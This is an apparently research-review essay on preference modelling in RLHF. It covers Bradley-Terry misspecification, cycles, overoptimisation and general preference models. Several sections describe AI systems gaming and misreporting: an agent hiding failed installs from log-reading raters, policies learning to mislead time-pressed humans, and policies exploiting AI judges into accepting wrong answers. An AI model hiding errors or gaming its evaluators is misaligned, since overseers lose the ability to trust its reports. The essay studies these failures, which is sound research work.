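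The Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly at the top of the table, where every rater can check the answers, and at the bottom, where none can. The fit is worst in the middle, where half the raters still recognise a correct answer. A developer who monitored only the fit would see a mild problem appear and then go away, while the scores shifted from favouring correct but clumsy work to fully penalising it.

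This complicates the premise that misfit grows as policies get stronger. In this example, it grows only until half the raters can no longer check the outputs, and then shrinks. At the bottom of the table, a general preference model would favor fluent mistakes as strongly as the Bradley-Terry score does, so switching to it would not help. The loss $L(s)$ would be zero once the policy had completely outgrown its raters.

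The result depends on whether raters who cannot check the outputs all use the same cue. If they use different cues, the misfit can persist or grow. The premise therefore depends on how raters behave when they cannot judge the outputs, particularly whether they all err in the same way.

### Cycles that come from noise

Guessing can produce cycles in the labels, so counting cycles is not enough to show that the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified. If a rater guesses on the three pairs among A, B and C, there are eight equally likely outcomes, and two of them form a cycle. A rater who guesses on every pair of nine responses will produce about 21 cycles among the 84 possible triples, even though a Bradley-Terry model with equal scores fits the true probabilities perfectly.

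The absence of cycles is no more reassuring. A rater who ranks nine responses at random produces none, because any single ranking is transitive.

The conditions that psychologists use to test for transitivity therefore apply to probabilities, not individual labels. Weak stochastic transitivity, which Tversky tested, requires that if raters prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time, they also prefer A to C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the rate for A over C to be at least as high as each of the other two rates. Bradley-Terry preferences always meet both conditions. Rates of 80% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 60% for A over C meet the weak condition but not the strong one. A cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A more than half the time, breaks both. Preferences can meet both conditions and still not fit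 the Bradley-Terry model. The rates of 55%, 55% and 88% in the earlier example meet both, but no set of scores reproduces them.

Checking these conditions requires repeated labels on the same pair. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by a 60% majority, collecting one label per pair reveals the cycle only 28% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected if raters guessed at random. Even with 75% majorities, the cycle appears only 44% of the time.

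Collecting more labels per pair helps only if the analysis uses the size of the majorities as well as their direction. With 101 labels per pair, majorities among raters who are guessing still form a cycle a quarter of the time, though typically by only about 54% to 46%. A better test is to add up the log odds around the loop, a sum that must be zero under the Bradley-Terry model. For a true cycle of 60% majorities, the sum is about 1.2, with a sampling error of about 0.35 at 101 labels per pair, so the test would usually detect the cycle.

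If each repeated label comes from a different rater, developers cannot always tell from the pooled rates whether individual raters switch cues or belong to groups with different rankings. When every choice follows some fixed ranking, the three rates in a cycle cannot all exceed two thirds, according to the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues use. A cycle that breaks this limit therefore points to switching. To distinguish the two explanations in weaker cycles, developers would have to show the same rater the same pair several times, far enough apart that the rater doesn't remember the earlier answer.

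### Raters who see only part of the work

Sometimes raters know how to judge the work but cannot see all of it. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show the user a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case mathematically. In their model, an agent's run $\vec{s}$ has a true value $G(\vec{s})$, but the rater sees only an observation $\vec{o}$, such as the log. The rater forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ about what happened and judges the run by its expected value under that belief:

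$$V_B(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}), \qquad p(\vec{o} \succ \vec{o}') = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[V_B(\vec{o}) - V_B(\vec{o}')]\big).$$

Here $\kappa$ sets how reliably the rater picks the log that looks better.

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent can leave the error message in the log or hide it. Suppose skipping CUDA is worth 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −3. A rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The rater therefore values the silent log at −0.3, higher than the −1 for a visible failure. With $\kappa = 1$, the rater prefers the hidden failure 67% of the time, whereas a rater who knew the truth would prefer it 12% of the time. A rater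 who saw only the logs would usually prefer the visible failure only if they put the chance of a hidden one above one third.

If a given run always produces the same log, the rater assigns that run the same value in every comparison. That value is a Bradley-Terry score, and Lang and colleagues show that RLHF with unlimited comparisons recovers it up to a constant. They describe part of the problem as "model misspecification" because standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything. In the narrower sense used here, the Bradley-Terry model is correctly specified and the raters are wrong. A general preference model fitted to the same choices would also favour the hidden failure.

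"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not also maximise the rater's score, the RLHF policy must do at least one of two things. It may make raters overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the optimal policy's, for example by hiding errors. Or it may sacrifice real value so that raters underestimate its work less. For example, an agent may install a package successfully but print no message by default. If raters are too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to print long logs that they would rather not read.

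Knowing the rater's beliefs does not always solve the problem. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The comparisons therefore show only the average value of the two runs, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is, and very different pairs of values could produce the same choices. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

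Making the model more realistic can introduce misspecification. If the same run can produce different logs, or raters have different beliefs about what silence in a log means, the chance of preferring one run to another is an average of several logistic curves. In general, no single score reproduces such averages, for the same reason that no single score fits a population of raters divided into camps. Lang and colleagues note that beliefs can differ from person to person, but their results on the policies that RLHF produces assume a single rater and logs fully determined by what the agent did.

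### Raters under time pressure

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with people that tested whether RLHF teaches language models to exploit raters' limits. The researchers trained two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

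For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers ten minutes per program.

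| Task and reward | Raters' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The raters put in as much effort as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the raters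 devised. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong.

The raters judged one output at a time, so the experiment cannot reveal cycles, but several results suggest that they shared a cue rather than guessing. In the first row of the table they were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after training. For programs, the two-test reward correlated at 0.59 with a rater's verdict, close to the 0.63 between two raters and higher than the 0.49 between a rater and the truth. A shared cue would make a Bradley-Terry model fit well.

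Later work has weakened the evidence that ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the questions received the passage. The policy received a version cut so heavily that about 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable. On those questions, it could improve its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

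Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment with a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again hid the passage from the reward model and truncated it for the policy, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would find the corrected model's remaining mistakes more convincing. They also found milder truncation in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were incomplete, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

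*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that truncation is common outside the largest laboratories, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. Withholding it is reasonable for a reward model that stands in for such raters, but this does not explain why the policy should lack the passage too. Without the passage, the policy cannot know the answer, so it is a poor stand-in for a model that has outgrown its raters.

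The test for the three faults gives a different result for each part of this experiment. The people who accepted wrong answers could see the passage, and more judgements from them would only repeat the mistake, so that is rater error. The reward models did not take the passage into account, which is closer to estimation error, because with unlimited comparisons on these same questions a large enough network could learn the raters' judgement of each response with or without the passage. The programming reward did not include a preference model, so the form of the Bradley-Terry model cannot have caused that result.

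*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language became more common. On political questions, the use of weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Evaluators again rated responses one at a time, so the results show that satisfaction can be high while honesty declines, but not whether one score could describe the evaluators' preferences.

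### Persuasion by volume

Current models can be very persuasive without any training against a particular group of raters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with skilled people in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid for their research.

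The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them still left a gap of 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits.

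Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of just 0.05 with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

Nobody in these experiments chose between two responses, so the experiments do not test the Bradley-Terry model directly. But if raters in RLHF respond to the number of claims in the same way, a score that rises with that number would describe their choices well. A policy could then earn a higher reward by adding claims without checking them. Collecting more comparisons or using a general preference model would not correct the scores, because the error would come from the raters rather than from Bradley-Terry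 misspecification.

The AI's advantage held on all ten topics and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 participant groups examined. This is more consistent with a weakness that most people share than with a split into rival camps, although the study compared AI persuaders with human ones, not one cue with another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an earlier study that identified factual richness, not model size or personalisation, as the main source of persuasive power.

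The earlier study (Hackenburg et al., 2025) suggests that a larger policy is not automatically more persuasive, but a policy rewarded during training for packing in claims could be.

The AI's effect on opinion had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. A rater who labels a response straight after reading it would record the larger effect. But unlike these participants, a rater who compares two contradictory responses knows that one of them must be wrong, even without being able to tell which.

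## What experiments with stronger policies show

The claim that models exploit rater mistakes more as they scale came up in the discussion of *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about AI alignment that Zack Davis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024. It could be true even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right. Several experiments bear on this claim by training policies of different sizes against the same reward model or judge. Other experiments change the form of the preference model but mostly keep the policy the same.

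### Overoptimisation when one score is the truth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by replacing raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against those models, and tracked the gold score.

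They used reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores.

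Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both. The larger policy gained less from training, but it started from a higher level.

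This design can detect only estimation error. The gold model is right by definition, so there is no rater error, and its labels all come from one score, so they contain no cycles. The larger policy was also no bigger than the gold model, so the comparison provides little evidence about policies that have outgrown their raters.

Estimation error alone can make heavy optimisation fail, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show mathematically. In their simplified model, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. After $M$ comparisons, a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point can improve average quality by no more than

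$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term in the minimum limits how selective the policy can be, and the second reflects how many responses the data cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. A developer therefore needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons to make use of one more unit of KL divergence. If $p = 0.001$, 300,000 comparisons limit the gain to $3.6\sigma$, and ten times as many raise the limit only to $4.2\sigma$.

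Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses from a single 4-billion-parameter policy. The square-root-logarithmic form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The labels were always correct in some runs and contained random errors drawn from the Bradley-Terry model in others. The experiment therefore involved no misspecification, and it did not vary the policy's size.

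The bound applies to any method that uses the comparisons, so under these assumptions a general preference model could not beat it. If a policy gets worse under stronger optimisation, that alone is not evidence of misspecification, because the policy may have been optimised further than its data can support.

### Larger policies against the same judge

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give the most direct support for the informal claim. They trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. At every step, a language model with 4 billion parameters judged fresh pairs of a policy's stories, and they trained the policy on its choices with DPO. One version of this judge named the better story directly, and another reasoned first. Both had learned from the choices of a gold judge with 32 billion parameters, which had learned from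 Reddit votes on human-written stories. They measured the quality of the policies' stories by converting the gold judge's verdicts on them into Elo ratings.

| Policy size | When the gold rating peaked with the reasoning judge | Lead in peak rating with the direct judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Near the end of about 460 steps | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | Near the end | 113 (43 to 176) |
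| 4B | About step 320 | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 8B | About step 130 | 302 (158 to 573) |

With the reasoning judge, the 8B policy reached the highest peak of the four but declined earliest. With the direct judge, ratings rose with policy size throughout the range. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from which matches were used to compute the ratings, and would probably be wider if they included variation between training runs.

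This may not conflict with the earlier result from Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas Raychev and colleagues compared them at equal numbers of training steps. If a larger policy changes more with each step, it could peak after fewer steps than a smaller one but at the same KL divergence. The KL records from Raychev and colleagues are too uncertain to check this.

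The direct judge's advantage is also uncertain, because the gold judge answers directly too and may share the direct judge's biases. With the 4B policy and the 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peaks and chose the story from the direct judge's policy in 42, close to an even split.

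The judges were trained on human-written stories but had to assess stories written by the policies. If the gold judge stands for the raters, the resulting mistakes are probably estimation error, since more gold labels on the policies' own stories should correct them. Misspecification could also contribute. The judges compare two stories at a time, so their preferences can form cycles, but the DPO loss treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as a Bradley-Terry score, which cannot represent a cycle. Raychev and colleagues did not test for cycles or identify what made the larger policies decline earlier.

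### Whether the judge or the gap matters more

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a stronger policy exploits a judge more because it is more capable than the judge, or whether exploitation depends mainly on how good the judge is. It paired two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with several judges, for 12 combinations in all. The policies solved problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions. The reward for each solution was the judge's estimate of whether the result was correct, made without seeing the reference answer.

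Because the correct answers are known, Wang could measure the share of wrong solutions each judge accepted. The table below shows how far this share had moved from its starting value towards 100% after 101 to 150 training steps. A value of 50% means it had moved half that distance.

| Judge | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 83.4% | 80.2% |
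| Qwen2.5, 3B | 81.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37.4% | 41.4% |

Tripling the policy's size did not make any of these judges clearly easier to fool. The one apparent increase, with the 7B judge, disappeared after a correction for misread answers. The choice of judge mattered much more. Across all 12 combinations, final exploitation correlated at −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to separate correct solutions from wrong ones. It correlated at −0.30 with the gap in ability between judge and policy, with a 95% interval that included zero.

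The speed of exploitation also counted against the gap explanation. In one combination, the 3B Qwen judge was about six times the size of its 0.5B policy, while in another, the 7B judge was about five times the size of its 1.5B policy. If a larger gap protected the judge, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge, but its policy exploited it 3.5 times sooner at the threshold fixed in advance. A second pair of combinations gave a similar result, but Wang says that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

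Judges came to accept more of the policies' answers, but accuracy on held-out problems fell or barely changed. Wen and colleagues found much the same in their experiment with human raters. One accepted solution had the correct numbers of pictures drawn by three people, 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the 0.5B policy's did not detectably improve.

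This experiment isolates rater error, with the judge as the rater. It cannot detect Bradley-Terry misspecification because the judge assesses one solution at a time and its estimate is used directly as the reward, with no model fitted to comparisons. The experiment also barely tests policies that have outgrown their judges, since only one judge was smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

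### Changing the form of the preference model

Measuring the cost of misspecification requires training policies with and without the Bradley-Terry form. Recent experiments do this with the General Preference Model (GPM), a particular kind of general preference model that Yifan Zhang and colleagues introduced in the 2025 paper *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. In its simplest version, it places each response on a circle. If $\theta$ is the angle of response $y$ and $\theta'$ the angle of $y'$, the log odds of preferring $y$ are

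$$M(y,y') = \lambda \sin(\theta - \theta'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preferences. Each response beats any response less than half a turn behind it. Three responses placed a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle, and with $\lambda = 1.27$ each majority is 75%. But no fourth response can beat all three, because they do not fit within half a circle. To represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members, the model needs at least two circles, whose contributions it adds together.

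*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) compares a Bradley-Terry model with a GPM trained on the same preference data. It tests each with two existing methods, SPPO and GPO, which repeatedly sample responses from a policy and raise the probability of those the preference model predicts will win. All runs started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for this judge's bias toward long answers.

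| Method and preference-model size | Length-controlled win rate, Bradley-Terry → GPM | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry → GPM | Average length, Bradley-Terry → GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 40.0% → 36.1% | 42.1% → 45.6% | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8B | 42.6% → 39.5% | 40.9% → 41.6% | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| GPO, 2B | 42.2% → 37.7% | 44.2% → 48.3% | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| GPO, 8B | 40.4% → 39.0% | 38.6% → 41.5% | 1,969 → 3,249 |

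In all four cases, the GPM raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled one, so whether the new form helped depends on how one measures $V$. The GPM may have learned a preference for length more faithfully than the Bradley-Terry model did, or the policies may have exploited it more effectively. The table does not show which explanation is correct.

### The largest reported gain

Umer and colleagues report a much better result for their own method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL). With an 8B GPM, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with an 8B Bradley-Terry reward model. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

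GPRL changes more than the preference model, so this gap of 14.59 points doesn't measure the loss from misspecification. GPRL uses a GPM with three circles and treats each circle as a different dimension of quality. In each dimension, a response's score is its average margin over the other seven responses to the prompt. GPRL then rescales the scores so that they vary by the same amount in every dimension, and adds each response's scores together.

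Rescaling each score separately can change which response scores higher overall. Suppose a long, inaccurate response scores +0.5 on length and −0.05 on accuracy, and a short, accurate one scores −0.5 and +0.05. If those are the only two responses in the group, adding the raw scores puts the long one well ahead, at 0.45 to −0.45, but after rescaling they tie. A developer could apply the same step to several Bradley-Terry scores, such as one for accuracy and one for length, without representing any cycles.

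GPRL also controls drift by monitoring how much each dimension contributes to the variation between responses. If one dimension starts to dominate, GPRL reduces its weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

| Training setup, with an 8B preference model | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model | 41.92% |
| GPM with one circle | 44.21% |
| GPM with three circles, all dimensions rescaled together | 52.34% |
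| GPM with three circles, no drift control | 52.84% |
| Full GPRL | 56.51% |

The step from the first row to the second comes closest to changing only the preference model, because with one circle there is only one dimension to rescale and drift control has nothing to rebalance. The step adds 2.3 points, or 1.0 if the baseline is the 43.18% that Umer and colleagues report in an appendix for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate can be as large as about 1.8 points.

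The GPRL paper describes the one-circle model as similar to a Bradley-Terry score, but unlike such a score, it can represent a three-way cycle. Moving to three circles helps much more. Some of that gain may come from representing preferences better, since one circle cannot combine a cycle with a clear winner. But the same step gives GPRL several dimensions to rescale and balance. A version of GPRL with three Bradley-Terry scores would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not test one.

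The averaging also limits how much GPRL can use cycles. If a group contains equal numbers of three responses in a 75% cycle, each response's wins and losses cancel and all three get the same score, as they would from a Bradley-Terry fit. If the policy starts to write mostly A, the response that beats A gains an advantage in the next group, whereas fixed Bradley-Terry scores would not change.

The comparison also depends on when training stops. GRPO with the Bradley-Terry reward peaked before the third pass through the training prompts and then declined. The 41.92% comes from the third pass, so using its best result would presumably have narrowed the gap. Policies also overoptimise against a GPM. GPRL's length-controlled win rate fell from 55.92% after two passes to 47.82% after five without drift control, but was 56.47% after five with it.

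### Constructed cycles and ordinary comparisons

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a Bradley-Terry score with a GPM in its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model. The score is meant to capture the transitive part of preferences and the GPM the cyclic part, but the separation is imperfect. The GPM is purely cyclic only if its response vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The GPM had therefore probably absorbed some of the transitive part, so the size of the GPM term does not measure how cyclic the data are.

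Huang and colleagues tested whether the model could learn cycles by building them from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates four responses to each prompt on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They selected three responses and defined each preference by a different quality, so that A beat B on one, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. In some cases they added a fourth response that beat all three. HRC learned these preferences faster and more accurately than a GPM did. The GPM paper used a similar method to build its cyclic test data. These tests show that a model can represent cycles when they exist, but they don't measure how often raters produce them.

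On ordinary test data, the advantage was small. HRC's best average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a preference model can pick the best of several responses, was 57.6% with a 2B model, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8B model, it was 71.0%, compared with 70.1%. Small gains in accuracy also don't always produce better policies. In Raychev and colleagues' study, a judge that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of test pairs trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

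Huang and colleagues therefore also trained policies, using SPPO with each preference model in turn. The length-controlled win rates after three rounds were:

| Preference model | 2B version | 8B version |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.08% | 40.56% |
| GPM | 40.25% | 41.14% |
| HRC | 43.00% | 40.62% |

HRC's advantage over Bradley-Terry was 2.92 points with the 2B preference model but only 0.06 points with the 8B one. A larger Bradley-Terry model still gives each response one score, so if misspecification had caused all of the 2.92-point advantage, the larger model should not have removed it. Estimation error is a more natural explanation, although chance could also explain much of the change.

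The GPM slightly raised the length-controlled win rate here, but in Umer and colleagues' test with SPPO it lowered the rate by three to four points. The two groups used similar preference data and preference models of the same sizes, but they trained different policies and evaluated them with different AI judges. The effect of changing the preference model's form seems small enough for these differences to reverse it.

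### The missing comparison

An experiment has to vary both the policy's strength and the form of the preference model to show whether $L(s)$, the loss from misspecification, grows. Umer and colleagues applied GPRL to three more policies, two of which were much stronger at the start, but did not train any of the three with a Bradley-Terry reward. Huang and colleagues came closer by using their 2B preference models to train a second policy, Gemma-2-9B-it, as well as the original Llama policy.

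| Policy | Before training | Bradley-Terry with SPPO | HRC with modified SPPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.13% | 40.08% | 44.75% | 4.67 points |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 38.38% | 48.79% | 52.20% | 3.41 points |

The advantage was smaller for the stronger policy, whereas it should be larger if misspecification matters more as models outgrow their raters. This is weak evidence because the advantage differs by only 1.3 points between the two policies, which are similar in size. The training algorithm also changes along with the preference model, since the modified SPPO gives the transitive part extra weight early in training.

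None of these experiments varies policy strength and preference-model form together while keeping the algorithm fixed, and no other study that does so has come to light. A cheap first version could use Gao and colleagues' design with a different gold model. Instead of a single score, it would use

$$M(y,y') = s(y) - s(y') + t\,c(y,y'),$$

where $s$ is a score, $c$ is a cyclic part and the experimenter chooses $t$. At $t = 0$ the gold preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so any difference between the two kinds of preference model must come from estimation error or training. Raising $t$ adds a known amount of misspecification. Developers could then train policies of several sizes, each with a Bradley-Terry model and a general preference model, and see whether the difference grows with policy size when $t$ is above zero but not when it is zero.

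That would show what cycles of a given strength can do, but not how strong cycles are in real preferences. A fuller experiment would need human raters and the following features:

- **Policies:** several policies from one family, from small to very large, each trained to several levels of KL divergence.
- **Preference models:** a Bradley-Terry model and a general preference model built on the same network and trained on the same comparisons, with enough data to check whether the difference between them shrinks as data increase.
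- **Algorithm:** one method, such as SPPO, for both. It needs only the chance that one response beats another, which either model can supply, so both policies would have the same goal.
- **Labels:** fresh comparisons of each policy's own responses, with some pairs labelled many times so that researchers can measure the cyclic part directly.
- **Evaluation:** direct comparisons between the two final policies by new raters, and a separate check of true quality by experts with enough time or by tasks with known answers.

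The evaluation would have to be large. Suppose a policy trained with a general preference model beats one trained with a Bradley-Terry model 51% of the time when both are small and 53% when both are large. Detecting that two-point increase reliably would take about 10,000 comparisons at each size. It would also take several training runs, because results vary by chance from run to run.

If the win rate rises with policy strength, and still does so with more training data, misspecification is doing more harm by the raters' own standard, though it may not be doing more harm to true quality.

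## Whether AI judges give more consistent preference data

Even if human raters stay as inconsistent as they are now, developers can use language models to label the comparisons instead. These AI judges improve along with the policies. If they become more coherent as they become more capable, their choices will fit the Bradley-Terry model better, and the loss from misspecification, $L(s)$, could shrink as models outgrow human raters.

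Better AI judges make preference data more consistent only if they improve faster than the comparisons get harder. Cycles form when the cyclic part of a judge's preferences, $c$, is more than twice the quality gap between neighbouring responses, $g$, and stronger policies tend to lower $g$. If a new judge halves $c$ while a new policy halves $g$, cycles are as likely as before. Most studies compare weak and strong judges on the same items, so they can show that $c$ falls for a fixed $g$, but not that $c$ falls faster than $g$ as policies improve.

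### Coherence and scale

The main evidence that coherence rises with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between two events at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each model answered every question 20 times, ten with the options in each order.

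Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility to each event and checked how often the utilities predicted a model's preferred option in comparisons left out of the fit. The accuracy of these predictions correlated at 0.76 with MMLU scores, and was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated model that chose at random.

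Greater decisiveness could explain much of the fall in cycles. A judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly still gives circular labels to 13% of triples if its scores for the three responses are spaced one point apart and it labels each pair once. If a more decisive judge scores the same responses three points apart, the figure drops below 0.5%. The model fits both judges exactly, so the drop comes from less noise rather than a better fit. Averaging 20 answers per pair reduces this noise but does not remove it when two options are nearly equal.

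The utilities also come from a more flexible model than Bradley-Terry. Mazeika and colleagues use a version of Thurstone's model that gives each event its own variance as well as an average utility:

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{v_a+v_b}}\right).$$

Suppose three events have normally distributed utilities with averages of 2, 1 and 0, and the first has a variance of 15 while the others have 0.5 each. A model then prefers the first to the second 60% of the time, the second to the third 84%, and the first to the third 69%. These preferences contain no cycle and fit the utility model perfectly. But given the first two rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts 89% for the third, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three. The accuracy measure would miss this problem because it checks only which option a model prefers, not how often.

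A kayak and an asteroid strike are much easier to rank than two good answers to the same question. The results support the claim that larger models have more orderly preferences, but they are weak evidence about the close comparisons that strong policies produce.

### How consistently judges compare text

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the transitivity of two judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The judges compared responses from MT-Bench, a set of 160 prompts with six responses each. Wang and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders and combined the results in two ways. The first method used only the judge's verdict in each order and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The second averaged the probabilities the judge gave each response, then chose a winner.

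| Judge and method | Intransitive triples, with step-by-step reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdicts | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o, averaged probabilities | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdicts | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, averaged probabilities | 4.0% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o, the stronger judge, was more transitive than Llama under both methods. But the method mattered about as much as the judge, since Llama with averaged probabilities and no reasoning did about as well as GPT-4o with verdicts. Many of Llama's violations probably came from ties. The study counts a triple as intransitive if A beats B but both tie with C, even though this is not a cycle. Llama's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the responses, which creates many such ties. Averaging the probabilities preserves which preference was stronger.

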